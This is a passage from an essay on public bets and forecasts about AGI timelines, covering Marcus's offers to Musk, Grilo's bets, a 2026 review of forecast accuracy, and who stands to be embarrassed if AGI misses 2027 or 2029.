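In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, to be judged by Marcus's own list of five tasks. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched his stake, and other supporters raised the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's. Musk didn't reply. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, argued that Musk should either take the bet or admit that his predictions were "little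 more than off-the-cuff hunches".

In 2024, Musk predicted superhuman AI by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him a $1 million bet, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, soon raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus describes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk accepted neither offer.

Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believed, because he had reason to ignore the offer even if he was confident. The money meant nothing to one of the richest people in the world, and accepting would have given a critic publicity. If he had a 95% chance of ignoring such an offer when he believed his forecast and a 99% chance when he didn't, his silence should lower an onlooker's odds that he believed it by only about 4%. It does show that he preferred to make predictions without agreeing in advance on what would refute them.

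Marcus also got attention without putting any money at risk, because nobody accepted his offers. He may have been lucky that nobody accepted the one he made in 2022. Musk would have won that bet if AI could do just three of the five tasks by the end of 2029. AI was already close on the mathematical proofs by December 2026, and understanding films and novels doesn't look out of reach. Marcus and his supporters would probably have won the bet about 2025, but they could well have lost the $500,000 they offered in 2022.

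Grilo's offer is more serious because people have accepted versions of it. He has repeatedly offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or their supposed consequences, and has been willing to pay first. Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes the 2024 bet in which he donated to PauseAI. In May 2025 he made another bet with the forecaster David Manheim, staking $2,000 against $1,000.

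Someone who ignores Grilo's offer may lack spare cash, dislike the criteria or be unwilling to spend a week negotiating. One person who discussed a bet with him thought $10,000 might be too little to be worth the trouble. Silence is more informative when an offer removes these excuses and a confident public forecaster still won't name any terms. A counter-offer is better evidence than silence or a bare refusal. When Alexander told deBoer that he would accept the same bet for 2036, he revealed roughly when he expected large effects.

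### The record so far

Todd's October 2026 review is the broadest check of whose AI forecasts have been wrong. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they promised something in six months, it took six to 18 months.

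| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI handles three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | April 2026 |
| $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
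| $38 billion in yearly revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

Todd had put only a 7% chance on a mathematical breakthrough like the last one by December 2027, although he was more bullish than most. He blames many of his misses on expecting the faster progress that began in 2024 to fade, and on not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

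The sceptics have a better record on the economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Barnett had this combination of high scores and a normal economy in mind when he refused to treat his lost bet as a reason to expect AGI by 2029. So the review is strong evidence against the view that AI would stall, but much weaker evidence for any particular AGI date.

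It also doesn't vindicate the boldest forecasts. Musk's prediction for 2025 failed. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged that unlikely while giving the company some credit for making a prediction at all. If Todd's rule of thumb holds, Anthropic could miss its date by a year and still be closer than most of its critics.

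### Who would be embarrassed, and when

The table assumes that AGI hasn't arrived by each date and that nobody has deliberately slowed AI down.

| Who | Position | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Confident bet on eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Badly exposed, unless AI comes close | Depends on how late the tasks fall |
| AI Futures Project | AI that replaces human AI researchers probably arrives in 2027 | Exposed, especially because of *AI 2027*'s title | Badly exposed |
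| Musk | AI superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027; AGI by 2029 | Another missed date | Another missed date |
| Mowshowitz | A little under 50% on such an AI researcher in 2027; surprised if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 | Hardly exposed | Exposed |
| Alexander | 25% on AGI by 2027; median in the early 2030s | Hardly exposed | Slightly exposed |
| Metaculus users | Median of April 2030 for general AI | Hardly exposed | Slightly exposed |
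| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Not exposed | Badly exposed if no computer has passed |

AGI's arrival in 2027 would reverse most of this. Marcus has predicted that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he would have to explain why his prediction was wrong or dispute that the system was AGI.

The short-timeline side as a whole has more to lose at the second date, the end of 2029. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2027, its members could still point to colleagues who had always expected it a few years later. By the end of 2029, many of those colleagues would have been wrong too, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who according to Mowshowitz now expects superintelligence by 2030. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky would also have to repay the people who bet against them.

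AI safety advocates who never bet or named a year could also suffer. Lifland and colleagues predict an intelligence explosion in 2027 and call for an industry-wide pause in the same article. If the explosion has not happened by the start of 2028, opponents of regulation can quote that forecast against anyone who wants AI companies to move more slowly. One sympathetic reader expected such a backlash and wished *AI 2027* had warned of it more prominently.

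Much of that criticism would be unfair, because the case for safety work doesn't need a high probability of AGI in any one year. A 25% chance of losing control of a very powerful technology would justify a lot of preparation, even though the year would pass without incident three times out of four. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

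But advocates can't expect the public to work this out afterwards. Someone who relies on the most dramatic forecast to win attention in 2026 will share the blame if it fails. Advocates can best protect themselves by publishing a probability now and stating clearly what would change it. An advocate who had published a probability of 25% would lose little credibility in 2028, at least among people who check.

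A successful campaign for a slowdown would make the forecasts harder to judge. Lifland and colleagues' forecast applies only if companies don't deliberately slow down, so it wouldn't be proved wrong if a pause in 2027 kept it from coming true. That exception is reasonable, since preventing an outcome doesn't show that it wouldn't have happened otherwise. Brundage's bet has no such exception, although he wants a slowdown himself. Critics of the forecast could still argue that AI had been about to stall anyway.
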